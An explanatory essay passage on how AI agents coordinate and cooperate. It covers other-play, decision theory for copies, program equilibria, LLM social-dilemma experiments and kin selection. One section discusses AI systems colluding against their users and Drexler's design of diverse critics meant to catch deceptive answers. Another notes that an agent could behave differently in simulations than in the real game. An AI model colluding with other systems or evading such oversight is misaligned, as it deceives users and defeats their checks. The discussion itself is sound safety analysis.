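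With other-play, the agent learns to pull the tenth lever because its practice changes. Before each round, the training program shuffles the names of interchangeable options, separately for the agent and its practice partner. An agent that favours lever 3 may then see its partner pull any of the nine. Shuffling doesn't affect the tenth lever, because no other lever is worth 0.9. In symbols, other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where *J* is the team's expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did.

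The method has two weaknesses. Somebody has to specify which options are interchangeable, which is easy with levers but hard in a complicated environment. There may also be several equally good strategies. In the game with two levers and two rounds, the rules "repeat" and "switch" both stay the same however the levers are renamed, so two agents trained with other-play can still adopt different rules and fail to coordinate.

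Researchers have made progress on the first weakness. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover for themselves which changes leave the score unaffected, and they coordinate better with strangers as a result. Other researchers get a similar effect by making agents act more randomly than usual during training. But *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that all such methods work by suppressing arbitrary conventions. When several objects in a scene are equally good meeting points, suppressing conventions does not help agents choose the same one, so they need another cue, such as what they are both looking at. Some of these specialized methods may be unnecessary, since the agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) trained by self-play and still coordinated with strangers better than agents designed to do so.

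Language models share a great deal of background knowledge that the lever-pullers lack. Schelling's focal points depend on this kind of knowledge and other-play deliberately ignores it, but it does not always help. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Without an agreed code, she should remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used the lamp to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took the lit lamp to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as natural. Giving both agents the same written principles of coordination led them to remove the wall.

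Newer models have done much better when they can write and revise a strategy. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play several cooperative games, tested them against copies, and improved them. On one layout of a simulated kitchen, agents trained with other-play scored 149 with the partners they had trained with and 47 with partners from a separate run. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. The coding agents had the best scores with separately developed partners on all six layouts, and programs by different companies' models were also compatible. Some gaps remained, and Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120 on one layout. Most of these comparisons pair separate runs of the same model, which is an easier test than pairing strangers. Even so, coordinating with strangers now looks less like a permanent obstacle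 than it did in 2020, at least for general-purpose models. These comparisons don't measure how well copies coordinate without first writing and testing a program.

### Goals that almost match

The agents discussed so far have had exactly the same payoff. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that even a tiny difference between agents' goals can do a great deal of harm.

In their example, two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half, and the service is only as good as its worse half. People care only about this overall quality, and the agents almost share that goal. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is worse, 2 if the halves are equal, and 0 if its own half is better. If both choose 7, each gets 9.

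Now suppose one agent considers 6 instead. If its partner chooses 7, it gets 6 plus the full bonus, or 10, which beats 9. If its partner chooses 6, it gets 8, whereas 7 would have given it 6. If its partner chooses anything lower, the partner determines the quality and takes the bonus, so 6 and 7 are equally good. Choosing 6 is therefore never worse than choosing 7 and is sometimes better, and both agents can rule out 7. With 7 gone, the same comparison rules out 6, and so on down:

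| Change considered | If the partner is at the higher level | If the partner is at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 6 | 10 instead of 9 | 8 instead of 6 |
| 6 to 5 | 9 instead of 8 | 7 instead of 5 |
| 5 to 4 | 8 instead of 7 | 6 instead of 4 |
| 4 to 3 | 7 instead of 6 | 5 instead of 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 6 instead of 5 | 4 instead of 2 |
| 2 to 1 | 5 instead of 4 | 3 instead of 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 4 instead of 3 | 2 instead of 0 |

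Both agents end up at 0, where each receives a payoff of 2 and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this is the only equilibrium, and that typical learning algorithms would also converge to it if each agent learned only from its own payoff. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994.

An agent's payoff never differs from the overall quality by more than 4. If qualities ranged from 0 to 1,000, that difference would be negligible, but the agents would still end up at 0. This is consistent with the result of Emmons and colleagues that agents with nearly the same payoff can gain only a little by deviating, since each step down from a tie gains the deviating agent just 1. Their result limits what an agent can gain from one deviation, but not how far a series of deviations can lower the overall quality.

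The size of the quality steps matters as much as the size of the bonus. Undercutting by one level lowers quality by 1 and raises the bonus from 2 to 4, a net gain of 1. If the full bonus were only 1, with half of it for a tie, an agent that undercut would lose 1 and gain 0.5, so both agents would stay at 7. Agents start undercutting each other only when one step down in quality is worth less than half the bonus. In practice, quality can often be adjusted in very small steps, and then any bonus is large enough to start the undercutting.

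Removing the bonus would make 7 stable, but the agents might not reach it. Both choosing 0 would still be an equilibrium, because neither could improve the service by raising its own quality alone.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Everything that makes cooperation difficult for a helpful team also makes it difficult for AI systems that might conspire against their users. Eric Drexler builds on this point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. He restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

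Drexler disputes the belief that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude. He replies that collusion is easy when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can observe one another's actions, all know that these conditions hold, and can still succeed if a few of them defect. A designer can create the opposite conditions. Many different systems can propose answers while others compete to find faults in them. Each can receive only the information it needs, through a limited channel, and answer each question without any memory of earlier ones. Drexler stresses that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve the quality of the answers.

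A rough calculation shows why he emphasizes variety so much. If twenty critics each have a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive answer and decide independently, the deception escapes all of them about 12% of the time. If the critics are copies that always decide alike, it escapes 90% of the time, the same as with a single critic.

Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligences to cooperate against humanity, thinks such arrangements would fail. Systems much more intelligent than their designers would all benefit from getting around the restrictions, and they might well find a way that the designers had not considered. Their goals would not have to be similar, as long as they were not exact opposites. Others doubt that designers can withhold the conditions for cooperation in practice. Language models learn from much the same text, so they have a lot of common knowledge, and it is hard to limit communication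 between systems that use the internet. Adding more systems may not help either. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a coup needs only enough supporters, not everyone. This objection applies only where a plot can tolerate defectors, and Drexler includes critics so that a single defector is enough to expose the plot.

Drexler claims only that *some* arrangements would prevent collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. But he has not shown that developers will choose the arrangements that work. His case is strongest for systems that answer isolated questions under a designer's control. It is much weaker for long-running agents that share computers and messages, particularly if they are copies of one model, because such a group meets most of his conditions for easy collusion. If, as Chirra and colleagues' results suggest, programs written by different companies'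 models can coordinate without prior contact, buying critics from several companies may also provide less of the variety his design requires. Those programs had a common goal, though, while Drexler's critics would be competing to expose one another's mistakes.

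## The view that similar agents cooperate even when their interests conflict

When two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma and each tries to maximize only its own points, under the ordinary analysis both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The argument for cooperating is that both copies run the same program on the same input, so they will make the same choice.

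The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published this argument in 1983 and called its reasoning superrationality. A superrational player assumes that any equally rational player facing the same problem will reach the same answer. This rules out the outcomes in which one player gets 4 and the other 0, leaving a choice between 3 each and 1 each. The player doesn't have to like the other one, trust it or expect to meet it again. It also can't gain by planning to be the exception, because the other player would make the same plan.

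The argument holds only in a symmetrical game. A copy that bargains for a landlord and a copy that bargains for a tenant face different problems, so neither can assume that the other will make the same choice. Making the same choice can also cause the failure, as it did for the two identical taxis that should have taken different trips.

### Evidential and causal reasoning

Exact copies are rare. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* notes that two language-model agents would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt to count as the same agent. Even then, they could respond differently, because most models choose their words partly at random. So it matters how similar two agents have to be for the argument for cooperation to hold.

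Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's can then work out what to expect:

- If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*p*.
- If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, which averages *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*.

Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 4 − 3*p*, or *p* > 2/3. If the agents match 90% of the time, cooperating averages 2.7 and defecting 1.3. If they match half the time, one agent's choice is no guide to the other's, and cooperating averages 1.5 and defecting 2.5. In the payoff notation introduced earlier, the threshold is (T − S) / (T − S + R − P), so it falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable.

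This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should take the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. The calculation is wrong under causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects count. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, philosophers have argued over which theory is right since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict in 1969.

A causal theorist would say that this agent cannot influence the other agent's choice. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then averages 3*q*, and defecting averages 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, so defecting is better by one point for every value of *q*. The evidential reasoner avoids this result only by changing its estimate of that probability from *p* when it considers cooperating to 1 − *p* when it considers defecting, although neither action affects the other agent.

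A medical example shows why this looks like a mistake. If a gene made people enjoy early mornings and also damaged their hearts, getting up early would be evidence of heart trouble, but staying in bed would not protect anyone's heart. The gene causes both the early rising and the heart damage, just as the shared program causes both copies' choices.

Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that the two cases differ. People with the gene can notice that they like mornings before they decide when to get up, and the decision then gives them no new evidence about their hearts. Two copies have no such earlier evidence, because they share the reasoning itself and neither knows its conclusion until it has finished. The causal theorist's comparison also relies on outcomes that two exact copies can never reach. Copies that reason evidentially get 3 each, and copies that reason causally get 1 each.

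Causal theorists object that an evidential agent does well because it has a cooperative partner, and that it would have got 4 by defecting against that same partner. But their position has the awkward consequence that an agent should sometimes adopt a rule and later break it. Suppose a causal reasoner could edit its own program just before somebody copied it. The edit would affect both copies, so it should add a rule to cooperate with copies of itself. Once the copying is over, according to the theory, each copy should break the rule if it can.

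A newer proposal, functional decision theory, treats a choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places, so the actions of copies are logically linked and not just correlated. It also recommends cooperating with an exact copy. None of these theories explains how to build an agent that follows it. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced behaviour closer to causal reasoning, while others produced behaviour closer to evidential reasoning. An AI system may therefore end up following a decision theory that nobody chose for it.

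### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have another route to cooperation, which doesn't depend on settling the philosophical dispute. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value fighting global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and, we can assume, places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units of good. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither fund is selfish in the everyday sense.

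Suppose AI systems now manage the funds, and each can read the other's source code before it acts. Each fund's manager submits a program that chooses the fund's action. The simplest cooperative program, versions of which go back to the 1980s, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both managers submit it, both funds cooperate. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a manager who submitted anything else would get at most 1 instead of 3, because the other fund would defect. Neither manager therefore has a reason to change.

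This equilibrium is fragile because it requires exactly the same text. An extra space or a renamed variable would be enough to make both programs defect, even if they behaved identically in every other way. Two independently built systems would almost certainly differ by more than that, since each fund's software might contain code for its own causes. (Biologists discuss a related rule, in which organisms help others that carry a visible mark.)

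A program could instead try to predict what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But if the partner does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple program that avoids this, called ϵGroundedFairBot. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner playing against it and copies the partner's move.

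When the program plays against itself, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last. The probability that the chain continues beyond *n* runs is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which shrinks towards zero, so the program halts with probability 1. The chain takes 100 runs on average, and more than 1,000 in only about one in 23,000 games. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the answer of the run it started, all the way back to the real game. Both programs therefore always cooperate and get 3.

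Suppose one manager submits a program that always defects. ϵGroundedFairBot still cooperates 1% of the time, which gives the defector 4. The rest of the time, its simulation shows a defection and it defects too, which gives the defector 1. The defector's average is 1.03, far below the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Mixed strategies also do worse than always cooperating. If a halting program cooperates with probability *c* against ϵGroundedFairBot, then ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99*c*, and the program's average payoff is 1.03 + 1.97*c*. This rises with *c* to a maximum of 3 when the program always cooperates.

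The result assumes that a program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game. Under this assumption, ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs than the program that compares text does. These include a version of itself written in another language, a version that uses 2% instead of 1%, and any program that reliably cooperates with it.

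Barasz and colleagues (2014) and Critch (2019) found equilibria in which programs use proof instead of simulation. Each program searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two suitable programs of this kind do find the proof, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

A causal theorist can accept all of this, because the submitted program affects how the other one acts. The people who write the programs do the reasoning outside the game, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this leaves open how an agent should learn or reason for itself. The approach is also hard to apply in practice to language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Two developers could compare those numbers or run each other's models, but only if both were willing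 to disclose them.

### How language models play by default

Language models usually cannot read or run one another, so models told to act selfishly would need some other basis for cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common pool. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The models averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

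Almost all of that cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Other tests suggest more variety. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models from different providers and generations on 38 games and found that they play competitive games in much the same way but differ in how much they cooperate.

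Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games. They proved that each of four additions can make full cooperation an equilibrium even among entirely selfish players, given a long enough expected future for the two that rely on repeated play. In practice the additions worked unequally well:

| Addition to the game | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
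| Reputation: new partners each round, with a long record of past play | 0.23 | not computed |
| Reputation: new partners each round, with a short record | 0.32 | not computed |
| Repetition: the same partner for an unknown number of rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation: players may let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts: players may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

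The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that scored best became more common. Without any addition, the little cooperation there was disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts did best because they state the new incentives explicitly, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past play before using it. The ranking may also reflect how the researchers set up each addition.

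The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, which is how the additions were supposed to work. In the basic games, the models had no information about how similar their opponents were, so their low score there doesn't count against the argument from similarity. It does show how little the models cooperate without that information.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing a 20-round game against another copy of themselves. In each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, every point contributed returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8.

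In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model half the time that it was playing "another AI agent" and half the time, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told each model to put the common good first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of instructions.

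When a model believed it was playing against itself, its average contribution changed by up to about 4 points out of 10, but the direction depended on the instructions. All four models gave more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points, when both players were told to be selfish, and less when both were told to serve the common good. The increase fits the argument from similarity, but the decrease does not. Long and Teplica speculate that the models told to serve the common good became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

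The increase largely disappeared in a second study, in which the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasons before each contribution. Among selfish players, Claude Sonnet 4's increase shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5, and Qwen3's increase of 2.6 points became a decrease of 0.6.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instructions. The relevant copies here are those instructed to be selfish. When they were told they were playing against themselves, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 contributed less, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Even Qwen3's increase is weak evidence for superrationality, because the game lasts 20 rounds and a selfish player might contribute to keep the others contributing.

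Hofstadter's argument requires the other player to choose alike, not to be the same model. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these two factors in experiments on seven models, with more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. This is what an evidential reasoner would do, and it suggests that the models' apparent loyalty to copies is a prediction about what the copies will choose.

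### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether models cooperate more when told that the other agent is more similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave a figure, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly the other agent reasons and reaches conclusions. Each model answered ten times at each level of similarity.

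Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, they referred mostly to their own payoffs and hardly ever to the common good. They mentioned superrationality more often as the similarity figure rose, in up to 96% of answers. These models had the same selfish instructions as the ones that scored 0.072, and one sentence about similarity was enough to change their behavior.

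Many of the models treated the figure as the chance that the other agent would follow their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With a similarity of *b*, cooperating then gives an average of 2*b* and defecting always gives 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. (For payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the same interpretation would put the threshold at one third instead of two thirds, because an agent that defects by default always matches a defector.) When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and the payoff of a lone defector to 6, the threshold under this interpretation fell to 20%. The thresholds of three of the five models they retested also fell.

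GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Told that its opponent was 100% similar, it reasoned that defecting is the better choice for each player, so both would see this and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when similarity was 80%, but never when similarity was above 90%. At 80%, some of its answers compared an average payoff of 1.6 from cooperating with 1.4 from defecting, which is the evidential calculation with *p* = 0.8. At 100%, it reasoned like GPT-5.4 mini. A model can therefore accept that its opponent will do the same thing it does and still conclude that both will defect.

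Some models are also easy to fool. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the similarity figure when the prompt said it came from comparing random die rolls, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it. Gemma 4 nearly stopped cooperating when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference. The researchers point out that somebody could use a made-up similarity score to manipulate agents that respond this way.

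Cooperation also became harder with more players. If each of two other agents has a 50% chance of following a model's choice, the chance that both follow is 25%. In a three-player game, Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 did so at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated often.

To test the effect of honest scores, the researchers measured how often pairs of models agreed on existing tests and gave them the results. Scores from moral dilemmas and personality questions were high, and models given these scores recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were low, and models given these nearly always defected. The models paid little attention to which test best predicts behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma.

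Agents may not need a score if they can judge similarity from what others have done. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents built on large general-purpose models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. Their explanation is that such an agent predicts its own future actions the same way it predicts everything else. If it has found that its partner behaves like itself, its own leaning towards cooperation is evidence about what the partner will do.

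### Copies that defect together

Similar agents make matching choices, but they can match by all defecting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic reports this result in one sentence, without figures, so the report cannot show how often this happens. Its explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, software and context, so when these are alike, all the agents are likely to make the same bad decision.

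Training can push copies towards that outcome. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was told it was playing another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each instance gained 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the other lost 1. The training program sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those above the group's average.

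If half of the 16 answers cooperate, the cooperative answers average −0.07 and the defecting ones 1.07. The program therefore reinforces defection, as it does in any mixed group, even though a group that always cooperated would score 1 and a group that always defected would score 0. Cooperative answers do worse because, within a given group, each one gives up a point and gets nothing back, which is the reason causal theorists give for defecting.

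The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. When asked whether cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before the training. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on anything this direct, and the effect might be much weaker in more varied training. The effect also depends on how the program scores answers. If it had scored each answer against an identical one, cooperation would have earned 1 and defection 0, so the same procedure would have reinforced cooperation.

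## The view that selection decides which replicators cooperate

The training that taught Kimi K2.6 to defect would have taught it to cooperate if each of its answers had been paired with an identical answer. Biologists have studied much the same effect since the 1960s, mostly in organisms that cannot reason.

### Helping without a goal

Yeast cells that live on table sugar release an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell, and most of these sugars drift away to neighbouring cells. Making the enzyme takes energy, so a cell that makes it divides a little more slowly, while a neighbour that makes none can still use the sugars. This help requires no intention. The gene for the enzyme becomes more common if cells with the gene leave more descendants than cells without it.

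The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 to Dawkins's talk of selfish genes. Dawkins replied in *In defence of selfish genes* (1981) that biologists define "selfishness" and "altruism" by behaviour, not emotion. In this sense, an organism is altruistic if it improves another's chances of surviving and reproducing and worsens its own.

Altruism is hard to explain by selection because a gene for it leaves its carriers with fewer offspring than they might have had. Darwin worried about worker ants, which are sterile and spend their lives raising the queen's young, and he proposed that selection can act on a whole family. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a precise condition for altruism to spread.

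### Hamilton's rule

Suppose each replicator leaves one copy of itself if it neither gives nor receives help. Helpers give up *c* copies so that their partner can make *b* more, while non-helpers accept help but give none. Helpers make up a fraction *p* of the population. Each replicator meets its own type in a fraction *r* of its meetings, perhaps because the two grew up side by side, and a random member of the population in the rest.

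1. A helper meets another helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, so it leaves 1 − *c* + *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] copies on average.
2. A non-helper meets a helper only in random meetings, with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, so it leaves 1 + *b*(1 − *r*)*p* copies.
3. The difference between the two is *rb* − *c*.

Helpers therefore become more common if *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. This condition does not depend on the fraction *p*, so it is the same whether helpers are rare or common.

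If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, two helpers leave 3 copies each and two non-helpers leave 1 each. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper leaves none and the non-helper leaves 4. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma given earlier, with copies in place of points. With these values, the helpers' share grows only if *r* is above one third. If 10% of the population are helpers and *r* is one half, helpers leave 1.65 copies on average and non-helpers 1.15, so the helpers' share rises to almost 14% in one generation and passes half in the eighth. If *r* is a quarter, helpers leave 0.98 copies and non-helpers 1.23, and the helpers die out.

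An agent that reasons evidentially cooperates in this game if its partner matches its choice more than two thirds of the time. In an evenly divided population, a replicator that meets its own type in a third of its meetings, and a random partner in the rest, has a matching partner two thirds of the time, so the two thresholds agree. But the replicator does not predict what its partner will do, and selection produces the result over many generations.

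J. B. S. Haldane had sketched the idea in 1955 with the example of a rare gene that makes people jump into a flooded river to save a drowning child. The rescuer has a one in ten chance of drowning. If the child is the rescuer's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so five copies are saved for each one lost. For a nephew the ratio is 2.5 to 1, and for a first cousin it is 1.25 to 1.

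Common descent is only one source of assortment, the tendency of similar individuals to interact more often than they would by chance. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, also lists staying close to one's birthplace, preferring the same habitat, recognising a visible mark, and, in microbes, genes that move from cell to cell. Staying close to home may be the simplest, since it requires no ability to recognise relatives. However, neighbours also compete for food and space. In a model Peter Taylor analysed in 1992, the harm of competing with relatives exactly cancels the benefit of having them nearby, so staying close to home does not promote altruism.

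### Clones, and why universal similarity is not enough

For clones, *r* is 1 if they meet only one another, and the rule becomes *b* > *c*. A clone should then help whenever its partner gains more than the clone loses, even if the clone loses all its own offspring. Hamilton's list of relatedness values, which Wild and West (2026) quote in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, begins with "unity for clonal individuals". The cells of an animal's body come close to this case. Skin cells leave no descendants in the next generation, but they protect the egg or sperm cells that do.

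Wild and West analyze a less familiar sacrifice, in which offspring can stay where they were born or risk death by leaving. Suppose that each site has room for one adult, that its offspring are clones, and that half of those that leave die on the way. Their formula then implies that two thirds of the offspring should leave, a result that Hamilton and Robert May published in 1977. Leaving halves an offspring's own chance of winning a site. But when two thirds leave, half of those competing for each site are clones born there, so half of the leaver's chance of winning its birth site passes to its clones. Even if 90% died on the way, slightly more than half should leave.

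High relatedness does not make helping worthwhile by itself, because there must also be some way for a partner to gain more than the helper gives up. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, point out that many species reproduce by cloning, yet the gall-making aphids are the only major group of them known to be eusocial. (Eusocial species are those in which some adults give up much of their own reproduction to raise the young of others.)

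The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn thought that Hamilton's rule led to an absurd conclusion. All members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, so *r* should be close to 1 for any two of them, and selection should favour altruism towards everyone. This reasoning is now known as Washburn's fallacy. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more alike two partners are than two random members of the population. Nowak and colleagues give the formula

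*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*),

where *Q* is the average similarity of partners and *Q̄* is the average similarity in the whole population. If any two members share 99% of their genes and siblings share 99.5%, then *r* is 0.005 divided by 0.01, or one half, for siblings. For random partners it is zero.

The helpers in the earlier model show why the average matters. If 99% of the population are helpers and meetings are random, a helper leaves 2.97 copies and a non-helper 3.97, because both receive the same help but a helper leaves one fewer copy by giving it. Helping therefore declines even though nearly everyone is a helper. For helpers to persist, they must meet other helpers more often than non-helpers do.

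If all members of a population are identical, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Selection has no variation to act on, so it neither favours nor removes helping. A group of perfect copies might therefore go on helping until a copying error produces one that does not.

### When a way of coordinating can spread from rarity

Hamilton's rule in its simple form assumes that help is worth the same to everyone who receives it. That assumption fails in the stag hunt, where a stag hunter's effort helps only another stag hunter. Suppose that two partners who hunt the stag together leave 4 copies each, a lone stag hunter leaves none, and a hare hunter leaves 3 whatever its partner does. If partners meet at random and a fraction *p* of the population hunts stags, stag hunters leave 4*p* copies on average. They therefore take over if *p* starts above three quarters and disappear if it starts below.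 A single stag hunter among hare hunters leaves no copies, although everyone would leave more if all hunted stags.

With assortment, stag hunters leave 4[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] copies. When they are very rare, this is close to 4*r*, so they can spread from almost nothing if *r* exceeds three quarters. With less assortment, they need a head start:

| Relatedness *r* | Share of stag hunters needed before they spread |
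|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| Above 0.75 | Almost none |

The same condition follows from a broader version of Hamilton's rule, which van Veelen (2025) derives in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. This version has a separate term for benefits that arise only when both partners carry the trait, and the weight on that term, *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, depends on the trait's frequency, *p*.

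Once stag hunters pass three quarters of the population, they no longer need assortment, because they leave more than 3 copies each on average, approaching 4 as they become more common, while hare hunters leave 3. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma need assortment at every stage, since a defector among them always does better under random meeting. Selection therefore preserves coordination more easily than altruism, even though a new convention can be very hard to start. In a small population, chance may be enough to carry stag hunters past the threshold.

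In some prisoner's dilemmas, whether selection favors cooperation also depends on how common cooperators are. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* (2025) describes games between siblings in which the population can reach a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or either of two stable outcomes depending on where it starts. A stable mixture can arise even without sexual inheritance. Suppose mutual cooperation gives 3 copies, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If *r* is 0.4, cooperators settle at one third of the population, because they do better than defectors below that share and worse above it.

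### Green beards and secret handshakes

Replicators could produce their own assortment if helpers could recognise one another. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, makes them notice the mark in others, and makes them help those that have it. Dawkins used a green beard as the mark, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. Carriers need not be relatives, because they share the gene itself.

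Biologists have found some examples of one gene, or a few closely linked ones, doing all this, though it had seemed unlikely. In 1998, Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported that fire ant workers with a particular gene variant use smell to identify and kill queens that lack it. This variant is a hostile green beard, since it harms non-carriers instead of helping carriers. A gene in brewer's yeast makes cells stick together in clumps that protect them from alcohol, and cells with the gene stick mainly to one another.

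The economist Arthur Robson described a similar device in 1990, which he called the secret handshake. Suppose everyone in a population defects in the prisoner's dilemma and leaves 1 copy. A mutant then appears that gives a new signal, cooperates with any partner that gives the same signal, and defects against everyone else. It leaves 1 copy when it meets an ordinary defector and 3 when it meets another mutant. The mutants therefore never do worse than the rest of the population, and they do better once there are two of them that can meet.

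A mimic that gives the signal and then defects can exploit the successful mutants. When the two meet, the mimic leaves 4 copies and the mutant leaves none. The mimic does at least as well as the mutant against every kind of partner, so mimics spread until the signal no longer indicates cooperation and all the replicators are defecting again. A new signal could restart the process, and some biologists think that a steady supply of new signals might sustain this kind of altruism.

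Mimics are much less of a threat in the stag hunt. Mutants with a new signal can hunt stags with one another and hares with everyone else, so they pass the three-quarters threshold without help from relatives or chance. A mimic that gives the signal but hunts hares leaves 3 copies, while a mutant paired with another mutant leaves 4, so the mimic gains nothing by deceiving them. The signal has to be new, because if more than a quarter of those giving it already hunted hares, it would be better to ignore it.

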